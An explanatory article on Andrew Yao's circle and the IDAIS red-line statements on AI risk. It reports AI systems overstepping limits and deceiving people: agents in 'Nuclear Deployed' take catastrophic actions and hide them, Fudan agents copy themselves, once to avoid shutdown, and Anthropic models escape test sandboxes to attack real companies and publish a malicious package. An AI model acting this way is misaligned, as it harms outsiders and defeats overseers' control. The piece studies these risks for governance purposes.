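# Andrew Yao's circle at Tsinghua and Shanghai Qi Zhi, and China's cooperation on AI safety

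## Andrew Yao, his institutes and his warnings about AI

Andrew Chi-Chih Yao (姚期智) is a Chinese computer scientist who heads an institute and a college at Tsinghua University in Beijing and another institute in Shanghai. He is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and one of the most outspoken people in China on the possibility that AI causes a catastrophe. In October 2023 he founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a colleague at Tsinghua. At these meetings, scientists from China, the West and elsewhere draft joint statements about the dangers of AI and what to do about them.

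Yao has warned that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, could escape human control or be misused on purpose. Much of the worry is about loss of control, when people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. An irreversible loss of control would be an existential catastrophe, and an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally irreversible loss of humanity's future. Deliberate misuse could do comparable damage even if no system escaped human control.

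### A theorist with access

Yao was born in Shanghai in 1946, grew up in Taiwan and took his first degree there before leaving for the United States, according to *知彼知己*, a biographical article by 陳 (2026) for a Taiwanese outlet. According to the curriculum vitae on Tsinghua University's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*, he earned a doctorate in physics from Harvard in 1972 and a second, in computer science, from Illinois in 1975. He then held posts at MIT, Stanford and Berkeley and spent eighteen years at Princeton. He worked on the theory of computation, which studies what computers can do and what resources they need to do it. In 1979 he introduced communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to work something out when each holds only part of the input. He also helped to give cryptography and pseudorandom number generation their mathematical foundations. He won the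 Turing Award in 2000. In 2004 he gave up his Princeton chair for Tsinghua, and he later gave up his American citizenship.

None of this is research on the safety of neural networks, so Yao's reputation alone does not make his forecasts right, but it does get him heard. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, calls him perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China. Sheehan adds that this matters because the Chinese state fills its advisory bodies with academics and consults them as it drafts policy. Technology executives dominate the public debate about AI policy in the United States, but Chinese executives have less desire and less freedom to do so. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has written Yao a public letter of praise.

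Yao's standing also comes from his students. In 2005 he set up an extremely selective undergraduate programme in computer science at Tsinghua, known as the Yao Class. Its graduates include all three founders of the AI company Megvii, and others have gone on to American universities and AI laboratories. The Star's *A 75-year-old Harvard grad is propelling China’s AI ambitions*, which introduced him to foreign readers in 2022, focused on the Yao Class and its effect on Chinese technology. That record makes him hard to dismiss as an enemy of progress, which helps in a country whose leaders want to catch up with the United States.

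### The institutes and the circle

The Yao Class belongs to the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS), where computer scientists work alongside physicists and others. Yao has been dean of IIIS since January 2011, and in April 2024 he also became dean of Tsinghua's new College of AI. Both institutions work to advance AI. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, report that the college's stated goals are to pioneer AI research and train top talent.

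The same is mostly true of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which bears Yao's given name (Qi Zhi and Chi-Chih are two spellings of the same characters). According to a companion article by 陳 (2026), in *知彼知己*, Yao founded the institute, which brings universities and industry together in frontier fields, especially embodied AI. Embodied AI puts models into robots, vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world. Qi Zhi seems to contribute to AI safety more by convening than by publishing. It co-hosted the IDAIS meeting of July 2025 and is a founding member of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. For technical safety research in Shanghai, Sheehan points instead to the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory.

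Qi Zhi researchers contributed to one substantial safety study, *Nuclear Deployed*, from March 2025. Xu Wei, vice dean of IIIS and a principal investigator at Qi Zhi, was a lead figure on it. Xu and his Qi Zhi colleague He Tianxing have both signed IDAIS statements. The team had language models act as autonomous agents in high-stakes situations, such as a war or a pandemic, that forced trade-offs between being helpful, avoiding harm and being honest. According to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, the researchers ran 14,400 simulations across 12 leading models. Many of the models chose a catastrophic action nobody had asked for, then tried to cover it up. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a survey that covers the same experiment, highlights the finding that stronger reasoning often increased the risk.

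The scenarios were written to put models under pressure, so the counts do not show how often models misbehave in ordinary use. The link with reasoning ability is harder to dismiss, and if it holds up, making models more capable will not by itself solve the problem.

Of the ten papers that Yao's Tsinghua page lists as recent, six are about AI reasoning and mathematics, including two on proving theorems, and only one is about the extreme risks of AI. He is helping to build the technology he warns about, as are Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, his co-authors on the paper about risks, whose research made modern AI possible. Their work on the technology is part of why people listen to them.

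The other members of what might be called Yao's circle are colleagues who run their own organizations at Tsinghua and do not work under him.

- Ya-Qin Zhang knows the industry from inside. Concordia AI (2024) identifies him as a former president of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) as founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR).
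- Xue Lan advises on policy. He heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and counsels the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired the expert committee of the science ministry that in 2021 called for AI to remain under human control at all times.
- Fu Ying is the diplomat, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Her Center for International Security and Strategy has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security, and in 2019 she led work on a set of principles under which AI should be safe and controllable.

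The formal ties between them are light. According to a Tsinghua University page, Yao chairs the academic committee of Xue's institute and Zhang sits on it. They have a division of labour in which Yao can tell an audience that a technology has no known method of control, Xue understands regulation, and Fu knows how to raise either issue with a foreign government.

### From passing remarks to "a new species"

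By Sheehan's account, Yao began to mention AI safety in public talks around 2020 and spoke about it more often and more urgently from 2023, after ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to the subject. Another prominent Chinese scientist had already made a detailed case for concern. In 2021 Wen Gao, who directs a large AI laboratory and once briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper about systems that improve themselves until they far surpass human intelligence, and judged that the outcome would be catastrophic without countermeasures.

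The fullest text with Yao's name on it is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a short policy paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023). A first version came out in October 2023, and the journal *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024. Yao is its third author. Its other Chinese authors include Zhang and Xue, as well as Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law.

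*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024) starts from companies' shift towards generalist systems that can act and pursue goals on their own. Greater capability combined with greater autonomy could soon multiply AI's effects, and the abstract names large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control as the risks. The 2023 version, which Sheehan quotes, warned more bluntly that unchecked progress could end in mass loss of life and in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

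Bengio and colleagues write in the *Science* version that safety research is lagging, and that existing governance lacks the means to prevent misuse and recklessness and barely addresses autonomous systems. They propose combining technical research with rules that governments prepare in advance and adapt as the technology changes, following the model of other technologies where failure kills people. According to the journal's press release, carried in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, they also call for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their budgets on assessing and reducing the risks.

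Two months later, Zhou Bowen, the new director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, put the share of the world's resources going to alignment and safety at 1 per cent. Sun (2024) reported the remark in *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder*, from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai each July. The figure comes from a conference speaker and does not cover quite the same budgets as the paper's, but it suggests that the paper proposed something like a thirtyfold increase.

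Yao spoke at the same conference in July 2024 and went further than the *Science* paper. He said humans had suddenly found a way to create "a new species" many times more powerful than themselves, and asked whether they could be sure of coexisting with it. Singer and colleagues quote him as saying that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated", and he expressed no doubt about this. He left open whether the destruction would come from the nature of the machine or from malicious people.

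Yao sounded certain, but he predicted elimination only if nobody does anything, and he gave no date. Since somebody will always be doing something, the prediction is practically impossible to disprove. It works better as a claim about the burden of proof, that people who build something more powerful than themselves should give the rest of us a reason to think coexistence is possible. Yao and Zhou wanted research rebalanced towards safety at once. Wen Gao, also on the programme, felt less urgency and, despite his 2021 paper, described artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) as a distant prospect.

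That week Yao also told the conference that AI had made data security a hundred times harder to manage, and that the work needed lawyers, economists and governments as well as scientists. Sun's report gives no basis for the figure, which is best read as "much harder". Yao cited Alan Turing for the idea that nobody can predict what machines will do once they have enough computing power.

In February 2025, at the launch of CnAISDA in Paris, Yao talked about the growing number of technical safety teams in China. That June he made a narrower and more testable claim: "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people". Vanessa Cai reported it in the *South China Morning Post* on 24 June 2025. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, cites her article and his call for attention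 to "existential risks". By then there was some evidence for Yao's claim about deception, part of it from his own institutes. The agents in *Nuclear Deployed* had concealed what they did, and Singer and colleagues note that the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI had reported deception and feigned agreement with human values in advanced systems. This evidence showed a tendency that often grows with reasoning ability, but it did not establish that every sufficiently intelligent model will deceive people.

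A month later, at WAIC 2025, Yao told the financial news service Yicai that AGI was arriving faster than expected. *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) also reports that he was hopeful. He said that people everywhere can live better if safety governance is done well, and that Shanghai could become one of the world's main centres for it. He runs an institute in Shanghai, so the last claim is partly promotional. In April 2026 he attended the fifth IDAIS meeting, at the Royal Society in London, on AI-driven attacks on society.

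Yao may not believe everything he says about AI risk. Scholars in China rarely contradict the Party in public, and some may take up AI safety because it makes them look far-sighted. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three other researchers, accepts both points. It suggests being most suspicious when someone's interest is recent and thin, and less so when they voice it in China to Chinese audiences, because they are then unlikely to be trying to deceive foreigners. Yao does reasonably well by these criteria. His remarks go back to about 2020, before the topic was fashionable, and he made his harshest one in Shanghai in front of China's AI industry.

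### The missing guarantee

The Yicai interview also holds the argument that owes most to Yao's own field. AI safety matters all the more, he said, because AI, unlike traditional algorithm design, lacks theoretical guarantees. Jin gives this in a single sentence. Spelled out, the reasoning goes something like this:

1. The designer of a traditional algorithm can state exactly what it must do and prove that it does so on every permitted input.
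2. Nobody can do this for present AI systems, whose behaviour comes out of training.
3. General-purpose AI is arriving quickly and will go into a great many commercial products.
4. So society will come to depend on systems whose safety nothing in their design assures, and the assurance has to come from somewhere else, namely governance.

Yao's best-known puzzle shows what he means by a guarantee. In "Protocols for Secure Computations", from 1982, he imagined two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth to each other or to anyone else. They can do this, although it sounds impossible.

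Say Alice has *i* million and Bob has *j* million, where *i* and *j* are whole numbers from 1 to 10. Anyone can encrypt a number with Alice's public key, but only she can decrypt it. Bob picks a large random number *x*, encrypts it with her key to get *k*, and sends her *k* − *j* + 1. Alice decrypts that number and the nine that follow it. The *j*-th result is Bob's *x* and the other nine are in effect random, but all ten look alike to her, so she learns nothing about *j*. She divides each result by a prime number of her choosing and keeps only the remainders. (If she sent the full results, Bob could encrypt them again and work out *i*.) She leaves the first *i* remainders as they are, adds 1 to every later one, and sends Bob the list and the prime. Bob compares the *j*-th entry with the remainder of his own *x*. If they match, Alice did not alter that entry, so *i* is at least *j*. If they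 differ, Bob is richer. He then tells Alice the result.

Cryptographers later defined the requirement behind this exactly. A protocol is private for Alice if a program that knows only her fortune and the final answer could produce a record that no feasible computation can tell apart from the record of everything she sees during the exchange. This must hold for every possible pair of fortunes, and the same must be true for Bob. Neither of them can then learn anything from the exchange beyond what their own fortune and the answer already reveal. Researchers can prove that a protocol meets this standard under stated assumptions, for instance that nobody can break the encryption and that both parties follow the steps. The proof doesn't cover whatever the definition leaves out. For example, if Alice lies about her money, the protocol will still run correctly but compare the wrong numbers.

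The comparison with AI is difficult because nobody has a definition of safe behaviour for a general-purpose model as precise as the one for the millionaires' problem, where one can write down the right answer and say exactly what would count as a leak. Even applying a plain rule like "do not help anyone build a weapon" depends on what the person already knows, what they will do next and what other help they can find, and none of that is in the text the model receives. Premise 2 is therefore true, but more because nobody can state the theorem to be proved than because clever proofs are lacking. A critic may fairly ask whether Yao is holding AI to a standard that was never available. The first premise also overstates how much traditional software is proven correct, since most commercial programs run without any such proof and engineers rely on testing them.

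The point about testing is the stronger part of the objection, and Yao's warning from the month before partly answers it. Testing is a decent substitute for proof as long as the thing being tested behaves the same way when it matters. A bridge behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected, but a model that can deceive might do well in the test and badly afterwards. In that case, neither proof nor testing gives the assurance people want. The claim about deception therefore makes the argument from missing guarantees much stronger. The argument shows that the usual grounds for calling AI systems safe are missing, though not that the systems are dangerous. This is a reason for caution in proportion to what they can do.

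In the interview Yao did not define safe behaviour and turned directly to governance. The closest thing to a technical answer is a collective one, the Shanghai statement from the IDAIS meeting that Qi Zhi co-hosted that July. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, it calls for research into systems that are safe by design. Such research usually looks for new architectures and basic methods that are easier to interpret or that allow mathematical guarantees about behaviour. Narrower guarantees are already possible, as in a 2024 system on Yao's publication list for screening the world's DNA synthesis verifiably and privately. Its guarantee applies to the screening, regardless of any AI model that may have helped design the DNA. Progress on the models themselves is harder to find. Zhou has presented his laboratory's SafeWork-R1 as a step from making AI safe to making safe AI, but Logogram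 could see no obvious difference between its training and the standard method for a large language model.

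## The Oxford and Beijing statements: red lines for AI, 2023 to 2024

### Ditchley Park and the people behind the dialogues

The first IDAIS meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Some accounts mistakenly put it at Bletchley Park, where the British government opened its AI Safety Summit on 1 November. The two meetings are easy to confuse because the scientists released their statement on the eve of the summit and some of them then attended it. The four founders convened the IDAIS meeting, and the participants aimed to inform talks between governments, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

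FAR.AI, a research non-profit, organised the event, as its staff recount in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped develop it, then founded the Safe AI Forum to run the series. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the forum began as a project of FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024.

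IDAIS is a Track II dialogue, in which experts from different countries talk without formally representing their governments. Its meetings produce statements quickly. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that in Beijing in March 2024 the scientists spent the first day discussing research agendas and possible regulation, and agreed on a text at the end of it. On the second day they presented the text to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI. The Venice meeting that September followed much the same order. A text that two dozen people must agree on this fast has to be short (the Beijing statement has about 600 words), and they will be tempted to settle their disagreements with a vague adverb.

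Philanthropists pay for much of this. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $500,000 in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*. The foundation Good Ventures lists two grants to the Safe AI Forum, totaling $1,167,513, which the funder Open Philanthropy recommended. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists another $450,000 for 2025 and 2026. Together, these contributions come to about $2.1 million. The forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to the series' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. All of these donors are Western, which could feed suspicion in China, though Chinese institutions have co-hosted both meetings held there.

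### The Oxford statement

CHAI lists nineteen signatories, four of whom held posts in China: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zhang Hongjiang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI). The signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". In the near term they worried most about misuse, since people could easily get round developers' safety filters and AI might soon help terrorists to build weapons of mass destruction. They also saw a serious risk that future systems would escape human control altogether. They added that even systems that do what their designers want could destabilise existing institutions.

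They recommended that governments require registration from anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents, and require independent audits of frontier developers' security and their models' safety. Developers would have to give the authorities their risk assessments and their predictions of how their systems will behave, which would let auditors check the predictions against what happens. The scientists also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

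The statement came out in English and Chinese, and the Chinese version is stronger in two places. In the English version, AI "may" pose an existential risk, while the Chinese uses 将 ("will"). In the English, developers should show "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross red lines. In the Chinese, they must prove this to obtain regulators' approval, which is much closer to a licence. Hurried translation may explain both differences, but the Chinese signatories did not sign a softened version.

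In the Oxford statement, the scientists recommended defining "clear red lines" but did not say what they should be. They wanted any system that crossed one to be terminated immediately, along with all its copies, through fast and safe shutdown procedures that governments would maintain together. This is hard to apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Once a developer has released one, nobody has a list of the copies or a way to shut them all down. A government that took the shutdown clause seriously would have to stop the most capable open-weight models before release, which the signatories did not mention.

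### Five red lines and a plan to enforce them

Five months later the Safe AI Forum and BAAI hosted the second meeting in Beijing, on 10 and 11 March 2024, and Geoffrey Hinton joined. The organisers' page marks 25 people as signatories of the Beijing statement, although Concordia AI counted 24 in its newsletter AI Safety in China. Thirteen of the 25 came from China, among them Fu Ying and Xue Lan. Several ran or worked for companies, including Zhang Peng, founder and chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer of language models; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok; and Tian Tian, chief executive of the AI company RealAI. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic signed.

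Concordia AI's editors found Zhang Peng's and Li Hang's signatures notable because neither had expressed much concern about frontier AI before. They also noted that the statement has no binding requirements, so the two companies had made no concrete commitments.

The signatories warned of catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes" and took Cold War scientific contacts as their model. They then specified the red lines that the Oxford statement had left undefined. The wording in the table comes from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

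| Red line | What no AI system should do or be able to do | What a regulator would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance"; this covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability | Whether the system can do it when nobody helps |
| Power seeking | Take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence" | What the system does in use, and how much power its task calls for |
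| Weapons | "Substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | How much further people get with the system than without it |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | Whether the system can carry out such an attack, and what the damage would cost |
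| Deception | Be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other four lines | Whether the people testing the system have a false picture of it |

To enforce the red lines, the scientists wanted states to immediately start registering models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Registration should let governments see the most advanced AI within their borders and curb the distribution and operation of dangerous models. National regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements, and access to global markets would depend on passing an international audit.

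The auditors in that audit would examine a country's regulations, and a country whose rules fell short would lose market access for its AI. In an interview that month, Xue Lan compared global rules on AI's bottom lines with those on civil aviation safety. Losing market access would be a weak penalty for the United States and China, which are the leading developers and also two of the largest markets. Either could fail the audit and still sell at home, and open-weight models can spread across borders without market access.

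The Beijing statement puts the burden of proof on developers, who should "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the red lines, for instance by rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Mathematical proofs are out of reach for general-purpose models, for the reasons Yao gave, so in practice developers have to rely on testing. The Beijing statement defines the red lines, which the Oxford statement did not, but it replaces Oxford's demand for immediate termination with a weaker penalty.

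The Beijing statement repeated the demand that a third of research budgets go to safety, now addressing it to both developers and government funders. Not every signatory asked for that much when speaking for himself. Later that March, Zhang Hongjiang, who had signed both statements, called for at least 10 or 15 per cent, even as he cited a figure of 95 per cent for safety's share of research costs in the nuclear plant equipment industry. The figure Ya-Qin Zhang gave publicly was also below a third. The bigger difficulty is that neither statement defines safety spending. Training that stops a chatbot from insulting customers also makes it a better product, and a company that can count all such work will reach a third much faster than one that can count only research on loss of control. A third is also an enormous sum if the research budget includes the cost of computing.

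### Ability and conduct

Most of the Beijing red lines concern what a system can do. The exceptions are the line on power seeking, which concerns what a system does, and the line on weapons, which depends on the effect on other people. A regulator can test an ability before release by telling the system to do something and checking whether it succeeds. To judge conduct, the regulator has to watch the system in ordinary use for as long as it runs, and good conduct so far is only indirect evidence of how the system will behave later.

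Red lines on ability are therefore easier to check, but they rule out much more. An agent that can administer servers at a professional level can probably install a copy of itself on one. Read strictly, the red line on replication forbids any such agent that can access its own parameters, however well it behaves. The signatories presumably accepted this because a system that copies itself beyond its operators' reach, even once, may be impossible to recall.

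Whether a model has crossed the line also depends on what counts as the "system". A model may have the skill to copy itself while the access controls around it make copying impossible. It has crossed the line if the system is the model alone, but not if the system includes the access controls. Under the second definition, the regulator is inspecting those controls.

The qualifiers are also vague. "Unduly" implies a due amount of power, and nobody has said what that is for an agent whose user has just handed over a set of passwords. "Substantially" needs a baseline. Today's models may help a would-be weapon designer much more than a library does, but each new model may help only a little more than last year's. A regulator who compares each model with last year's could approve every model in a series, even if the last one is extremely dangerous. Citing the weapons conventions does not help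 much, since they bind states and don't cover nuclear weapons. "Serious" financial loss means a different amount for a bank than for a small shop.

The scientists knew that the red lines needed work, and they asked for methods to "operationalize" them before there was a meaningful risk of any system crossing them. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at what is now the UK AI Security Institute, has since shown one way to do this for replication. It divides replication into 201 tasks in four areas: acquiring resources, getting hold of a model's weights (its trained parameters), setting up copies on other computers, and persisting there. A regulator could set a pass mark on tests like these, though somebody would still have to decide how many passes amount to a crossed line.

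### Replication: the Fudan experiments and after

In December 2024, nine months after the Beijing meeting, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had already crossed the replication red line. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two open-weight models, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. They needed open weights because a copy of an agent that runs on OpenAI's servers still depends on those servers.

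The researchers placed each model in a scaffold, a program that lets it plan, issue commands to a computer and read the results. The agent started in the folder that held its own code and parameters. The researchers told it to replicate itself as a running instance on the local device, then did not intervene. A trial counted as a success if a separate copy with the same functions was running at the end, which sometimes took more than 30 steps. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine of ten. Neither model refused in any trial. In three of its trials Llama failed to work out how to replicate itself, and in some runs it started a dummy server and treated that as the copy's underlying model. In one failed attempt an agent shut down its own model to resolve a suspected network port conflict.

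Ten trials are too few to estimate the exact rate well (for Llama, the result is compatible with anything from about 19 to 81 per cent), but the rate hardly matters for a red line about ability, because one clean success is enough to show that a model has it.

Many readers were unimpressed, because the researchers had told the models to copy themselves and given them the tools and files to do it. Computer worms have also copied themselves for decades without being seen as a threat to humanity. The strength of the objection depends on how the red line is worded. It would be decisive if the line concerned conduct, since an agent that follows an order has shown no inclination of its own, but it is much weaker if the line concerns ability, because giving the order is how one tests an ability. The line as written also contains the phrase "approval and assistance", and the Fudan agents clearly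 had approval. If a system crosses the line whenever either of the two is missing, then whether these agents crossed it depends on whether a command line and a folder of files count as assistance. The researchers supplied those and left every step of the plan to the model. On that reading, the agents probably did cross the line, though in very easy conditions, and the line is stricter than most people would want.

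The team's shutdown experiment deserves more scepticism. An agent copied itself before it was switched off, but the researchers had inserted code that detected the shutdown signal and commanded the agent to replicate first. The result is therefore no evidence of a will to survive. The researchers presented the setup as something a malicious person could do.

In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested more systems on a harder task. The agent now had to get past an authentication step on a target device, find out which software was missing, move its weights across and start everything up. Eleven of 32 systems managed it at least once, the smallest with 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10 per cent at that size to 70 per cent at 123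 billion. In another scenario, an agent working on an unrelated task learned that people meant to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. This is closer to the behaviour people fear, though the researchers had built the scenario to see whether it could happen.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested agents on more ordinary work, such as balancing the load between machines on a realistic cluster of servers, and recorded whether they launched copies of themselves along the way. Launching more copies is a normal way to do that job, so the study also shows how unclear "explicit human approval" can be. An administrator who gives an agent control of the cluster may not have approved every copy it launches.

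By May 2026 the assistance had shrunk further. In Palisade Research's *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate*, agents found a weakness in a web application on another machine, broke in, extracted credentials and set up a working copy of a model there, along with their own scaffold and prompt. The copy could then attack the next machine. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 122 billion parameters, succeeded in 6 to 19 per cent of attempts, and Qwen3.6, with 27 billion, succeeded in 33 per cent on a single graphics processor. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent, but it was copying Qwen's weights, not its own. That may not cross the Beijing red line as worded, since the copy is neither Opus itself nor, presumably, a system of similar ability, though this makes little practical difference to the owner of the infected computer.

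Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) explains the practical worry that shutting down one infected computer no longer ends the attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test machines to "soft jelly" and expected a company network with even a medium level of monitoring to be much harder to attack. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports other researchers' argument that an agent's autonomy, persistence, objectives and access matter far more than whether it can start a second copy. Both points are fair, but they are arguments for a different red line. The scientists' red line concerns the ability to self-replicate, which open-weight models can now do across a network of weakly defended machines.

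These results also undermine the enforcement scheme. A register with a high computing-power threshold would miss a 14-billion-parameter model, and in Palisade's test a small model did better than a larger, slightly older one. The Beijing statement also allows for capability thresholds, which look like the only useful kind for replication.

### Cyberattacks: the incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. In September it published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident.

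All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access, and when the exercise went badly it looked elsewhere.

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded the users' email addresses, read their data and deleted an account.
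- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it within about an hour. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security vendor's live database.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated companies' machines and cloud accounts, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 took over a stranger's machine and read one person's private information, after it had tried repeatedly to abandon the task.

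The damage described probably did not amount to "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Somebody had to clean up, and the person whose account disappeared has reason to complain, but Anthropic's reports describe the harm in terms of records, accounts and credentials. The worst impact in the July report was access to several hundred rows of a company's data, and two of the three organisations in that report had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

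The line, however, is about what a system is able to do, and on a plain reading these models crossed it. They worked for 10 to 34 hours at a stretch with nobody guiding them, and in the July cases they got in by basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Losses were small because of luck and the choice of victim, not because of any limit on the models' abilities. Anthropic believes that all fifteen systems that installed the package belonged to security firms, which scan new software in sealed environments. Had they belonged to hospitals or payment processors, the same package could have done serious harm.

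A developer can reply that these were not the systems it sells. The models ran without the usual cyber safeguards, and Anthropic found that the filters on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But these filters are separate from the model itself, so the reply holds for customers who use the model through Anthropic's service, but not for someone who steals the weights.

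Anthropic's re-runs show that a more capable model can behave much better than a less capable one. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 per cent, and Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in the comparison, did so in 33 per cent. A regulator that measured only ability would miss this improvement.

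The incidents also make "unduly" more concrete. Mythos 5 needed an email account to get its package published. It sought a phone number to get the account, and tried to find cryptocurrency and use payment credentials to get the number. Each step increased what it could do in the world. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents. This was a clear case of power seeking if the term means taking access and resources that nobody granted, but not if it requires a wish for power. A regulator could check only the first meaning from logs.

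The episode shows a difficulty with the burden of proof. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, partly because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. In September, the company called the behaviour misaligned and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Tests before release had given no warning of a problem this severe. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but a regulator who had asked for a convincing demonstration in the spring would have received one that was sincere but mistaken. The models also attacked outsiders during the kind of tests the scientists had asked for. A laboratory can only find out whether a model is able to cross a red line by letting it try, so the test environment needs as much security as anything else the company runs. Anthropic's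 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model also took unauthorised actions.

### Self-improvement with permission

The replication line also covers self-improvement, including the creation of new systems "of similar or greater abilities", but it forbids this only without human approval and assistance. A company that has its models develop their successors has approved the work, and it is also assisting as long as its staff supply the computers and the direction. The wording therefore allows the most likely route to AI that improves AI.

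Anthropic's investigation is a modest example. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts for signs of further incidents, and language models graded most of the experiments. The company concluded from such grades that extra alignment training makes biased reasoning rarer, a finding that can shape how it trains the next Claude. People approved all of this work, designed the graders and read the outputs they flagged, but by Anthropic's own account they could not check all the outputs by hand.

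This is useful safety work, and a red line should not ban it. But approval can consist of no more than signing a research budget. "Assistance" may prove the more demanding requirement, because staff who only give their consent are no longer assisting in any ordinary sense. To enforce that requirement, a regulator would need to know how much of the research people still do themselves.

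## The Venice, Shanghai and London statements: enforcement, deception and misuse, 2024 to 2026

### Safety as a public good

The Beijing statement set out red lines but only briefly outlined how to hold developers to them. The third IDAIS meeting, held in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, focused mainly on enforcement, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Policymakers and the former Irish president Mary Robinson joined the scientists on the second day. The signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* include Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic, the first signatory to list a post at a leading American AI company.

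The scientists called AI safety a "global public good". Economists use "public good" for something, such as the light from a lighthouse, that people can enjoy without paying and without leaving less for others. Safety research fits this definition fairly well, since if a laboratory in California publishes a reliable way to stop models from deceiving people, Shanghai becomes safer too. Public goods also tend to be underfunded, because everyone hopes that somebody else will pay. The signatories argued only that the risks are global, so governing them has to be global as well. They wanted states to "carve out" safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

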